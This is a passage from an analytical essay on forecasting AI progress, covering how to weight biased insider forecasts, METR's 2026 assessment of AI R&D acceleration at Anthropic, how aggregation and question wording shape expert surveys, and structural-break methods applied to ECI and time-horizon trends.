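He gave his reasons for the cut in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought a big increase in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, might produce a large jump in 2025, but it had not. Time horizons had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. He expected them to double about every 170 days over the next two years, which put him between the two trends, much as Todd was in early 2025.

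Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes the next models, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, as well above his expectations, and Opus 4.6 as exceeding his expectations again. Two surprises in a row were too many for him to dismiss as ordinary variation. He had also underestimated AI on large software tasks whose results are easy to check. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought they were about 20 times as long.

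Cotra, who now works at METR, changed her mind even faster. In January 2026 she forecast that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she guessed that the best time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She may have overcorrected. The 12-hour estimate had a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test included few tasks that long.

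A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they should already have made any change they can predict. A long run of revisions in the same direction suggests bias. Greenblatt revised his forecast in opposite directions, which does not suggest bias but does show that his forecast at any one time could be substantially wrong.

### How much weight should a biased source get?

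A forecaster can correct a source's bias if they know how large it is. They can then give more weight to sources whose remaining errors are small and less to sources that repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose that, after correction, outsiders' errors have a standard deviation of a, an insider's have a standard deviation of b, and the two have a correlation of r. The weight on the insider that minimises the expected squared error is

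w = (a² − rab) ÷ (a² + b² − 2rab)

and the outsiders get the rest. When the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and the formula becomes a² ÷ (a² + b²).

Suppose outsiders' forecasts of benchmark scores are unbiased, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. Insiders know more, so their errors have a standard deviation of only 5 points, but their forecasts are 20 points too high on average.

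| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Outsiders alone | 100 |
| Insider alone, uncorrected | 425 |
| Equal average, uncorrected | 131 |
| Insider alone, corrected | 25 |
| Equal average, corrected | 31 |
| 80% insider and 20% outsiders, corrected | 20 |

The insider's uncorrected forecasts are the least accurate in the table, and including them makes the average worse. After correction, the insider is four times as accurate as the outsiders by this measure, and the best forecast gives the insider most of the weight. If the outsiders predict a score of 50 and the insider predicts 82, the insider's corrected forecast is 62 and the weighted forecast is about 60. A simple average of the uncorrected forecasts would be 66.

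If the insider's and outsiders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives the insider a weight of 100%, because the outsiders are less accurate and mostly wrong in the same way. Shared errors also limit how much several insiders can add to one another, just as they limited the evidence from the four XPT questions.

The correction works well only if the bias is fairly stable. Suppose the insider is still 20 points too high on average, but this bias varies from one forecast to the next with a standard deviation of 15 points. Subtracting 20 then leaves a variance of 25 + 225 = 250, and the insider's best weight falls to 29%. The combined forecast has a mean squared error of 71, which is still better than ignoring the insider but much worse than the 20 it would have if the bias were constant.

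For AI companies, nobody knows the bias that precisely. Amodei's forecast about code was too early, while Anthropic's public statement in August 2026 may have been too cautious, so a single correction would not suit both. The natural way to correct a forecast of a date is to multiply the waiting time. Todd's range centers on doubling it. The midpoint of Amodei's three to six months is 4.5 months, and doubling that gives nine months, the early end of Greenblatt's estimate. This match is encouraging, but it involves only one forecast, and Todd's rule came later.

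Even without a correction, giving some weight to company leaders' forecasts would probably have helped recently. Generalists expected slower progress than occurred and leaders expected slightly faster progress, so averaging their forecasts would have cancelled some of the error. In self-driving, doing the same would have made forecasts worse whenever outsiders were already too optimistic.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

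Forecasters would need to rely less on insiders' opinions if independent people could examine the evidence. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 was the most thorough attempt at this so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

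METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which METR estimated a pace 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the estimate was 1.4. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

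METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is roughly 0.7). That put this part of their *AI 2027* scenario five months behind reality. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to Mowshowitz.

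This is the best evidence that specialists should have listened to insiders more. Mowshowitz argues that people with access to the private data had been saying publicly for some time that AI research was accelerating, and he was surprised that METR's report surprised anyone. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that some AI company researchers they respected expected automated AI research sooner than they did, but they did not give this much weight. By November, all of the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasters expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027.

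The staff surveys look less absurd too. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she worked out how productive researchers would have to be to double the overall pace. More computing power for training also improves models, so the researchers' part, better algorithms, would have to advance two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

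rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power)

and with computing power unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve. The agreement is striking, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions, and the staff reports have the same weaknesses as the earlier surveys.

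#### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is plausible because details of a successful training method would help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

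The redactions matter most for the estimate that AI causes 80% of the acceleration, because they hide METR's reasons for it. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) offers a competing economic explanation, which is that Anthropic may be progressing faster partly because it has more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli at first largely agreed with METR, but came to think that people were revising their forecasts too quickly. If he is right, the pace depends more on how fast Anthropic can add computing power and less on AI speeding up its own development. Outsiders can't determine from the published data how much each factor contributes.

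METR reports that even with access to the redacted material, both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outside forecasters have even less evidence. They can decide how far to trust METR's judgement, but METR has made few such assessments, so there is hardly any record from which to estimate its errors.

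A small survey suggests that the right evidence could bring generalists and specialists closer together. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked ten superforecasters and eight specialists in AI forecasting whether AI progress would become three times as fast for a two-year period before 2029. The superforecasters' median was 8% and the specialists' was 20%. When they were asked to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 18% and 20.5%. With so few people the figures are only suggestive, but most of the gap closed without anyone giving the specialists' opinions more weight. AI developers are the most likely to see such results first, and they decide how much of them to publish.

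## Do averaging and question wording hide fast progress?

A group's published forecast may not show that some of its members expect fast progress. Suppose ten people estimate the chance that AI will pass some test next year, and seven say 2% while three say 60%. The table shows four ways to combine their answers and the logarithmic score of each combined forecast, where lower is better.

| Method | Combined forecast | Score if AI passes | Score if it fails |
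|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 19.4% | 1.64 | 0.22 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.9% | 2.67 | 0.07 |
| The same, extremized | 0.15% | 6.51 | 0.001 |

The geometric mean of odds, also called pooled odds, is an average on the logit scale, where 2% is −3.89 and 60% is 0.41:

(7 × −3.89 + 3 × 0.41) ÷ 10 = −2.60 logits, or 6.9%

Extremizing pushes a combined forecast away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1. For example, multiplying by 2.5 turns a forecast of 6.9% (log-odds of −2.60) into 0.15% (log-odds of −6.5).

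### When each method makes sense

The median is a good choice if extreme answers are usually typing errors or misreadings. The three optimists could raise their answers to 99% without moving it. But if they know something the others don't, the median won't reflect it.

The mean suits a group in which some people understand the question, others don't, and nobody can tell which are which. Picking one of the ten forecasters at random gives a 70% chance of a 2% forecast and a 30% chance of a 60% forecast, for an average of 19.4%, the group's mean. By the Brier score, the mean beats the median of 2% if events that split a group this way happen more than 10.7% of the time, which is halfway between the two combined forecasts.

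Pooling odds makes sense if people who give extreme forecasts have good reasons for them. In an example from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), forecasts of 1% and 10% have a mean of 5.5% and a pooled value of 3.2%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the mean barely changes, to 5.05%, but the pooled value drops to 1.0%.

A single forecast of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%. Adamczewski re-analysed a survey of AI researchers in which many had answered 0% or 100%, so he had to replace the extreme answers with milder ones before he could pool the odds. When he raised answers below 10% to 10% and lowered those above 90% to 90%, the result was roughly the ordinary mean. The same adjustment to the ten forecasts above gives a pooled forecast of 19.5%, also close to their ordinary mean.

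Extremizing is justified when forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose three people start at even odds, and each finds a different fact that triples the odds. Each forecasts 75%, so any average of their forecasts is also 75%. Someone who knew all three facts would put the odds at 27 to 1, or 96%. Multiplying the average logit by three gives the same answer. But if all three people found the same fact, 75% is correct and extremizing makes the group overconfident.

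If the article is wrong, extremizing makes the forecast even worse. Multiplying the log odds by 2.5 turns a shared error of one logit into one of 2.5 logits. Extremizing this way would have cut the XPT superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold by 2025 to about 1 in 12,000, and the experts' 8.6% to 0.27%.

The usual formula also assumes that forecasters started from 50%. If the ten forecasters had instead started from a base rate of 1%, their evidence would have raised their average to 6.9%, and extremizing should raise it further. Multiplying the distance from 1% by 2.5, in log-odds, gives about 60%. The same ten answers can therefore produce 0.15% or 60%, depending on the starting point, which we can't tell from the answers alone.

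### What averaging has achieved

The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the XPT's resolved questions, the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If accuracy followed a bell curve, that gain would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. The median may even have beaten a forecast of no change, though the evidence for this is weak. The gain was measured across all subjects combined, so it doesn't show how much taking the median helped on AI questions.

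There seems to be no published re-analysis showing that another method of combining forecasts would have reduced the tournament's AI misses. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* compares medians, means and pooled odds for the XPT's forecasts of human extinction, which nobody can score yet. Atanasov (2023) cites research suggesting that forecasters' skill may affect a crowd's accuracy more than how organisers collect or combine the answers.

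The survey that Adamczewski re-analysed shows how far a mean and a median can differ on AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey, which asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 about many milestones. Some estimated the chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within a certain time. Others answered the same question about every occupation.

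| Machines outperform people at | Within | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| Every task | 20 years | 35% | 30% |
| Every task | 40 years | 55% | 50% |
| Every occupation | 10 years | 6% | 0% |
| Every occupation | 20 years | 12% | 2% |
| Every occupation | 50 years | 25% | 10% |

The median is lower in every row because a minority gave much higher probabilities than everyone else. When Adamczewski fitted a curve to each person's answers and extended it over several centuries, the median began below the mean but eventually overtook it. The median therefore understates the chance of early arrival relative to the mean, and forecasters need to notice that chance to anticipate a jump.

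Adamczewski still used the median for his headline result, although he had very low confidence that it was an improvement. He put the 20% point at 2048, whereas Grace and colleagues' curve for tasks reaches it in 2031. Using the median accounts for only part of that difference, because he also mixed in the later dates that people gave for occupations.

Taking the median of many forecasts doesn't necessarily produce one that is too low. The AI Digest survey's combined forecast was the median of each respondent's median, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and it was about right on benchmarks for 2025.

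### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues randomly chose half their respondents to give the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible by a stated year. Both formats describe the same belief, but the median answers about machines doing every task were far apart.

| What the survey asked for | Median answers |
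|---|---|
| The time until a stated chance | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years |
| The chance within a stated time | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |

In Grace and colleagues' combined curves, forecasts from people who gave years reach a 50% chance after 17 years, while forecasts from people who gave probabilities take 34. AI Impacts (2017), the group behind the surveys, had seen the same pattern in 2016 among both AI experts and online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The group doesn't know which version of the question is more reliable, so it gives them equal weight in the surveys.

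Changing "tasks" to "occupations" had an even larger effect. The combined forecast gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. The gap was more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too. Jobs are made of tasks, so it is hard to see how machines could do every task decades before every job.

The word "occupations" may be only part of the cause. People in the occupations group first considered four jobs, including surgeon and lorry driver, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Reading "occupations" may also have led some people to consider physical work they would otherwise have overlooked. Some may have forecast when employers would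 adopt the machines, despite instructions to consider only what was feasible.

Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Six gave only the figure for tasks, which is the earlier date, one gave the figures for both tasks and occupations, and the other 13 gave neither. If this small sample is typical, the public has mostly seen the forecast of faster progress.

Conditional questions can also make a date look earlier. The LEAP experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumed that it would arrive before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Together, those answers imply only a 40% chance by 2050. Under the same assumption, experts gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, which puts the date for a 50% chance overall at about 2057. These estimates are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

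The most extreme wording effect appeared in a survey of the public by the institute. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' quantitative training might protect them from some of this effect.

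### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute then asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

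In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win. The institute corrected its report in early December 2025, after further arguments from the forum user titotal.

The difference can be large. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. The expected share is

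0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

The panelist should answer 35% if the organisers score squared error, as they do here, but 20% if they score absolute error. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, works through a similar case. Under the same assumptions, a panelist who answered 23%, the published figure, would give rapid progress only about a 5% chance.

Panelists may not have done any of this arithmetic. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it. Others may have simply given their probability of rapid progress, in which case the original report described their views correctly.

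The institute chose this design because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but organisers can count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts of them. Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking about other people's judgements helps separate a stubborn panelist's own view from the group's. He also said the report's main findings didn't depend on this question. titotal accepted much of this and suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario as well as a forecast of the votes.

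Bouchard originally objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, which could have biased answers towards faster timelines. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%. A LEAP report author replied to the original critique that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The software part looked much less demanding by February 2026, when METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, although METR's tasks are not freelance jobs. Both objections imply that the survey made panelists look more optimistic about AI than they were, so neither helps explain forecasts that were too low.

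### Forecasts that are old when they appear

A forecast can also go out of date between the day people make it and the day others read it. The last column shows how much METR's 80% time horizon would grow during each delay if it doubled every 4.2 months, as it has recently.

| Forecasts | Collection ended | Publication | Growth during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT | October 2022 | July 2023 | Almost 4 times |
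| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | January 2024 | About 1.5 times |
| LEAP's eighth survey | 11 May 2026 | 2 June 2026 | About 1.1 times |

Progress was slower in 2022 and 2023, so the first two figures overstate what happened. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out while the XPT's organisers were preparing their report. Readers who took its forecasts as current opinion in July 2023 were relying on predictions made before either release.

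Even a three-week delay can matter. By the time the institute published LEAP's forecasts of the end-of-2026 time horizon, Mythos Preview had nearly reached them. Delay makes expert opinion look more cautious than it may be on the day of publication, and anyone who bases a new forecast on the published one starts from old information. But delay doesn't explain why the forecasts were too low.

### Could another method have prevented the misses?

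Averaging and question wording change the size of the misses more than they cause them. When a group's median forecast for a benchmark is too low, at least half of its members also forecast too low. The median forecast from LEAP's experts for FrontierMath at the end of 2030 was 75%. Even if everyone above the median had predicted a perfect score, the mean would have been at most 87.5%, below the 94% that AI had reached by September 2026.

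Using the mean instead of the median would probably not have corrected the AI Digest revenue forecasts for 2025 either. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. For the mean to match the result, the upper half of respondents would have had to predict at least $44.8 billion on average, more than nine times the starting figure they saw.

The wording doesn't explain the Olympiad miss either. The XPT asked for the year in which AI would win gold, and the superforecasters' median was 2035, even though people who give years in AI Impacts' surveys tend to expect earlier dates than people who give probabilities.

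Forecasts about unsolved problems in mathematics lead to a similar conclusion. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem, without human help. Some respondents gave probabilities and others gave years. When asked about machines doing every task, those who gave probabilities expected it to take twice as long. If the same was true for the open problem, the shorter estimate was still at least 13 years. OpenAI released its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem three years after the survey, although the comparison is inexact because the survey required AI to work alone.

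A median can hide much more on a yes-or-no question that divides the group. On LEAP's Millennium problem question for 2030, the experts' median was 20%, with a quarter of them at 50% or more and a quarter at 10% or less. The mean was therefore between 20% and 45%, and may have been twice the median.

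## Can structural-break methods improve the forecasts?

Several recent forecasts were too low because forecasters assumed a pace of progress that was already out of date. A structural break is a date on which a trend's level or slope changes. Since about 1960, economists have developed methods to find such breaks and to forecast after them. These methods detect a break in AI progress in 2024. They could have improved forecasts made in 2025 and 2026, but not those of 2021 and 2022, which were made before the break.

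### A line with one bend

The simplest model of a break is a straight line with one bend:

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the score, t is time, and τ is the date of the bend. Before τ the last term is zero, so the score rises by b a year. After τ it rises by b + c a year. With a = 110, b = 8, c = 7 and a bend after two years, the line passes through 118 in year 1, 126 in year 2 and 141 in year 3. This equation allows the slope to change but not the level to jump, so to allow a jump as well, we add a constant that applies only from τ onwards.

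If we know τ, we can find a, b and c by least squares, which means choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data.

### Testing a date chosen in advance

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone proves nothing. In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test of whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. We fit one line to all n points and call its sum of squared errors R. Then we fit separate lines to the points before and after the suspected break, with errors R₁ and R₂. The test statistic is

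F = [(R − R₁ − R₂) ÷ 2] ÷ [(R₁ + R₂) ÷ (n − 4)]

The 2 is the number of extra coefficients, and the 4 is the total number in the two separate lines.

For AI there is a natural date to test, 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI has published ECI scores that include 17 successive records from December 2021 to November 2025. One line through the records leaves a squared error of 237. Separate lines leave 123 for the nine earlier records and 10 for the eight later ones, so

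F = (104 ÷ 2) ÷ (133 ÷ 13) = 5.1

Without a break, F would exceed 3.8 only 5% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence of a break. But the test assumes that the points scatter equally around both lines, and the earlier records scatter far more than the later ones. Some of the oldest scores are also very uncertain. For one model from January 2022, the 90% range is 94 to 127.

### Searching for the date

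Often nobody knows the date of a break in advance. If we look at a graph, pick the place where it seems to bend and run Chow's test there, we will find too many breaks, because random scatter nearly always makes some date look special. The threshold for declaring a break has to be higher to allow for the search. In a common case where one coefficient may change, it rises from 3.8 to just under 9.

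Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates. The analyst first sets a minimum length for each segment, such as 15% of the data. A computer calculates the squared error of every permitted segment and finds the combination with the lowest total. The analyst then tests one break against none, two against one, and so on, until another break no longer improves the fit enough. With 17 records, a 15% minimum allows segments of only three points, so it would be unwise to look for more than one break in the ECI.

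Another safeguard is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for every quantity estimated from the data:

BIC = n·ln(R ÷ n) + k·ln(n)

The model with the lower BIC is the preferred one. A straight line has k = 2 parameters, and a line with one bend has k = 4, because the date of the bend is also a parameter.

Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend in the ECI records. The best fit was 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Adding the bend cut the squared error from 237 to 138, which was enough to outweigh the BIC's penalty for extra parameters, so the BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. By Epoch AI's calculation, this multiplies the odds of a bend over a straight line by 5.7. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would now give the bend a probability of about 85%.

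Epoch AI randomly resampled the data 2,000 times to see how much the result depended on particular models. The bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the bend | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the bend | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

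The whole range of dates falls before the first reasoning models, but that doesn't necessarily rule them out as the cause. Epoch AI fitted a line that could change slope but not jump. If reasoning models raised the level all at once in September 2024, such a line would have to steepen earlier to reach the new level in time, so the best-fitting date would be too early. When Epoch AI ran the same test on METR's time-horizon data, the best-fitting date was October 2024.

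### How long a break takes to notice

Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress, and their method usually detected it within two or three months. They generated scores for simulated models and benchmarks, fitted a line with one bend, and reported an acceleration if the slope rose by more than a set ratio. Noisier data delayed detection far more than a smaller acceleration did.

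When progress in the simulation did not speed up, the method falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. As an invented example, suppose that progress doubles in 10 of 100 periods and the method catches nine of those. It would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so only about one alarm in five would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

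On real data, their method dated the break to April 2024 and found that growth had risen by a factor of 1.95. That is below their threshold of 2, so even with hindsight the method would not have reported the largest known acceleration in AI.

The BIC would also have been slow to detect a bend. The table shows which model it selects when we repeat the one-bend search on Epoch AI's scores after each new record.

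| Latest record | Date | Model with the lower BIC | Growth in points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | A bend in March 2022 | About 45, then about 6 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | A straight line | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 April 2025 | A straight line | 10 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | A bend in spring 2024, by a narrow margin | 8, then 17 |

A forecaster using this method would have waited a year for the right answer. In September 2024, just as progress was speeding up, the method would have indicated a slowdown because four noisy scores from late 2021 and early 2022 happen to rise steeply. Real forecasters would have had even less information, since Epoch AI calculated these scores later, partly from benchmarks that did not exist in 2024.

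A year's delay in accepting a break matters less if the new pace lasts. Anyone who accepted the break in April 2025 could have used the faster pace for all the forecasts that LEAP's panel began making that summer.

### Eight curves compared

A bend is only one way for progress to speed up, and Epoch AI's first analysis did not test it against smooth acceleration. The Epoch AI study of April 2026 did. It compared eight curves:

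- a straight line
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line that could bend once if the BIC justified it
- five curves that steepen gradually, from one only slightly steeper than a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors on later models. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves and measured again, repeating this until no models were left. The main score was the average error over the six months after the fitted data ended. This is a harder test than the BIC, because a curve that bends to follow noise will usually predict badly.

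The separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models after their initial jump. Sorting models by type has an advantage over splitting them by date, because the two types overlapped for months. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model released in February 2025, scored below o1, a reasoning model released the previous December.

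The result is weaker as evidence about forecasting. Epoch AI chose the categories in 2026, after reasoning models had proved important. In June 2024 there were no reasoning models, so nobody could have fitted the second line. On individual measures, several of the steepening curves did about as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters a great deal for long forecasts, because a straight line and a hyperbola that agree for six months can be far apart after three years.

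Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which is based on WeirdML, a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where developers can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of task may not accelerate in the same way.

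### The time horizon keeps doubling faster

Growth in METR's time horizon seems to have sped up more than once. The first three rows of the table come from Redwood Research (August 2025). The last comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
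| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10 times |

METR changed its tasks between these estimates, so part of the difference could come from the measurements. METR estimates how long a skilled human would take on each task, and some of those estimates rest on few attempts or no successful ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the error is the same factor for every task, it moves every model up or down by the same distance on a logarithmic graph, and the doubling time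 stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR had hired better programmers for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Another complication is that some doublings of a model's time horizon take less improvement than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger one.

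This makes the acceleration look more real. In METR's data, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023, and the best model reached about 30 minutes in October 2024. Over those 19 months, the record was in the range where progress is easiest. It then began doubling faster, even though each doubling had become harder.

### Forecasting after a break

A forecaster who finds a break still has to decide what to predict next. Michael Clements and David Hendry, who studied failures of economic forecasting in the 1990s, concluded that the worst failures usually came from unexpected shifts in level. A forecaster who keeps using the old model after such a shift will repeat the same error. Clements and Hendry recommended simple corrections that work even if nobody knows why the shift happened.

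One method is to add the latest error to the next forecast. Suppose that in April 2025 someone wanted to predict the best ECI score for 7 August, the day GPT-5 came out with a score of 150. In the Epoch AI data from September 2026, the trend for non-reasoning models gave a score of 136.4 for mid-April, but o3 scored 147.1, so the latest error was 10.7 points.

| Method | Forecast for August 2025 | Error |
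|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 138.4 | 11.6 too low |
| Old trend plus the latest error | 149.0 | 1.0 too low |
| Latest record plus the growth rate since September 2024 | 152.5 | 2.5 too high |

The third method drops the old trend and extends recent growth from the latest score. Clements and Hendry also recommended this in some cases. Both corrections would have removed most of the error over four months.

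Adding the latest error to the forecast works less well over longer periods if the trend's slope has changed too. In September 2024, o1-mini was 4 points above the old trend. Adding 4 points to the old trend for August 2025 gives 142.4, which is still 7.6 too low. Forecasters who use this correction have to update it often, which people who answer a tournament question once, years in advance, can't do.

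Corrections also make forecasts less accurate on average when nothing has changed. If the latest error was only noise, adding it to the next forecast carries that noise forward. With independent errors of equal variance, this doubles the variance of the next forecast's error.

#### How much old data to keep

After a change in slope, including old data makes the estimated growth rate misleading, but using only recent data makes it noisy. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that it can be best to keep some data from before the break, even when the date of the break is known.

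Suppose progress used to be 6 points a year but has been 14 points a year for the past two half-years. Each half-year gives an estimate of the yearly pace, with random error (standard deviation 8 points, an invented figure). The forecaster averages the latest few estimates.

| Half-years averaged | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 3 | −2.7 | 21 | 28 |
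| 4 | −4 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 | −6 | 8 | 44 |

Including one half-year from before the break makes the forecast slightly too low on average but more accurate overall. Including six makes it clearly worse. If the standard deviation were 4 instead of 8, the best forecast would use only the two recent half-years. So partly expecting a return to the old trend isn't necessarily a mistake, but the case for it weakens with every new result.

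When the date of the break is uncertain, Pesaran and Timmermann suggest averaging forecasts from several lengths of data. Cotra did something similar in January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours. Doubling every 210 days from that model's release gives about 18 hours by the end of 2026, and doubling every 135 days gives about 38. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, between the two trends, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours, a range that covered both.

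In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated up to 27 hours for the best public models, much closer to her January median than to her later guess of more than 100 hours. The comparison is rough because they used new, harder tasks. Still, it suggests that she forecast better by mixing the old and new trends than by reacting to one impressive model.

### The forecast for November 2026

We can check how close each trend would have come to the ECI's record in November 2026, which was 174. GPT-4 Turbo held the record in April 2024, at 127. The rest of the table uses Epoch AI's data up to the end of 2025.

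| Method | ECI in November 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 points a year from 127 | 149 | 25 too low |
| One straight line through all 17 records | 161 | 13 too low |
| 15.5 points a year from 127 | 167 | 7 too low |
| The line with a bend | 169 | 5 too low |

The bent line ends up higher than 167 because it passes through 129 in April 2024, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo's actual score.

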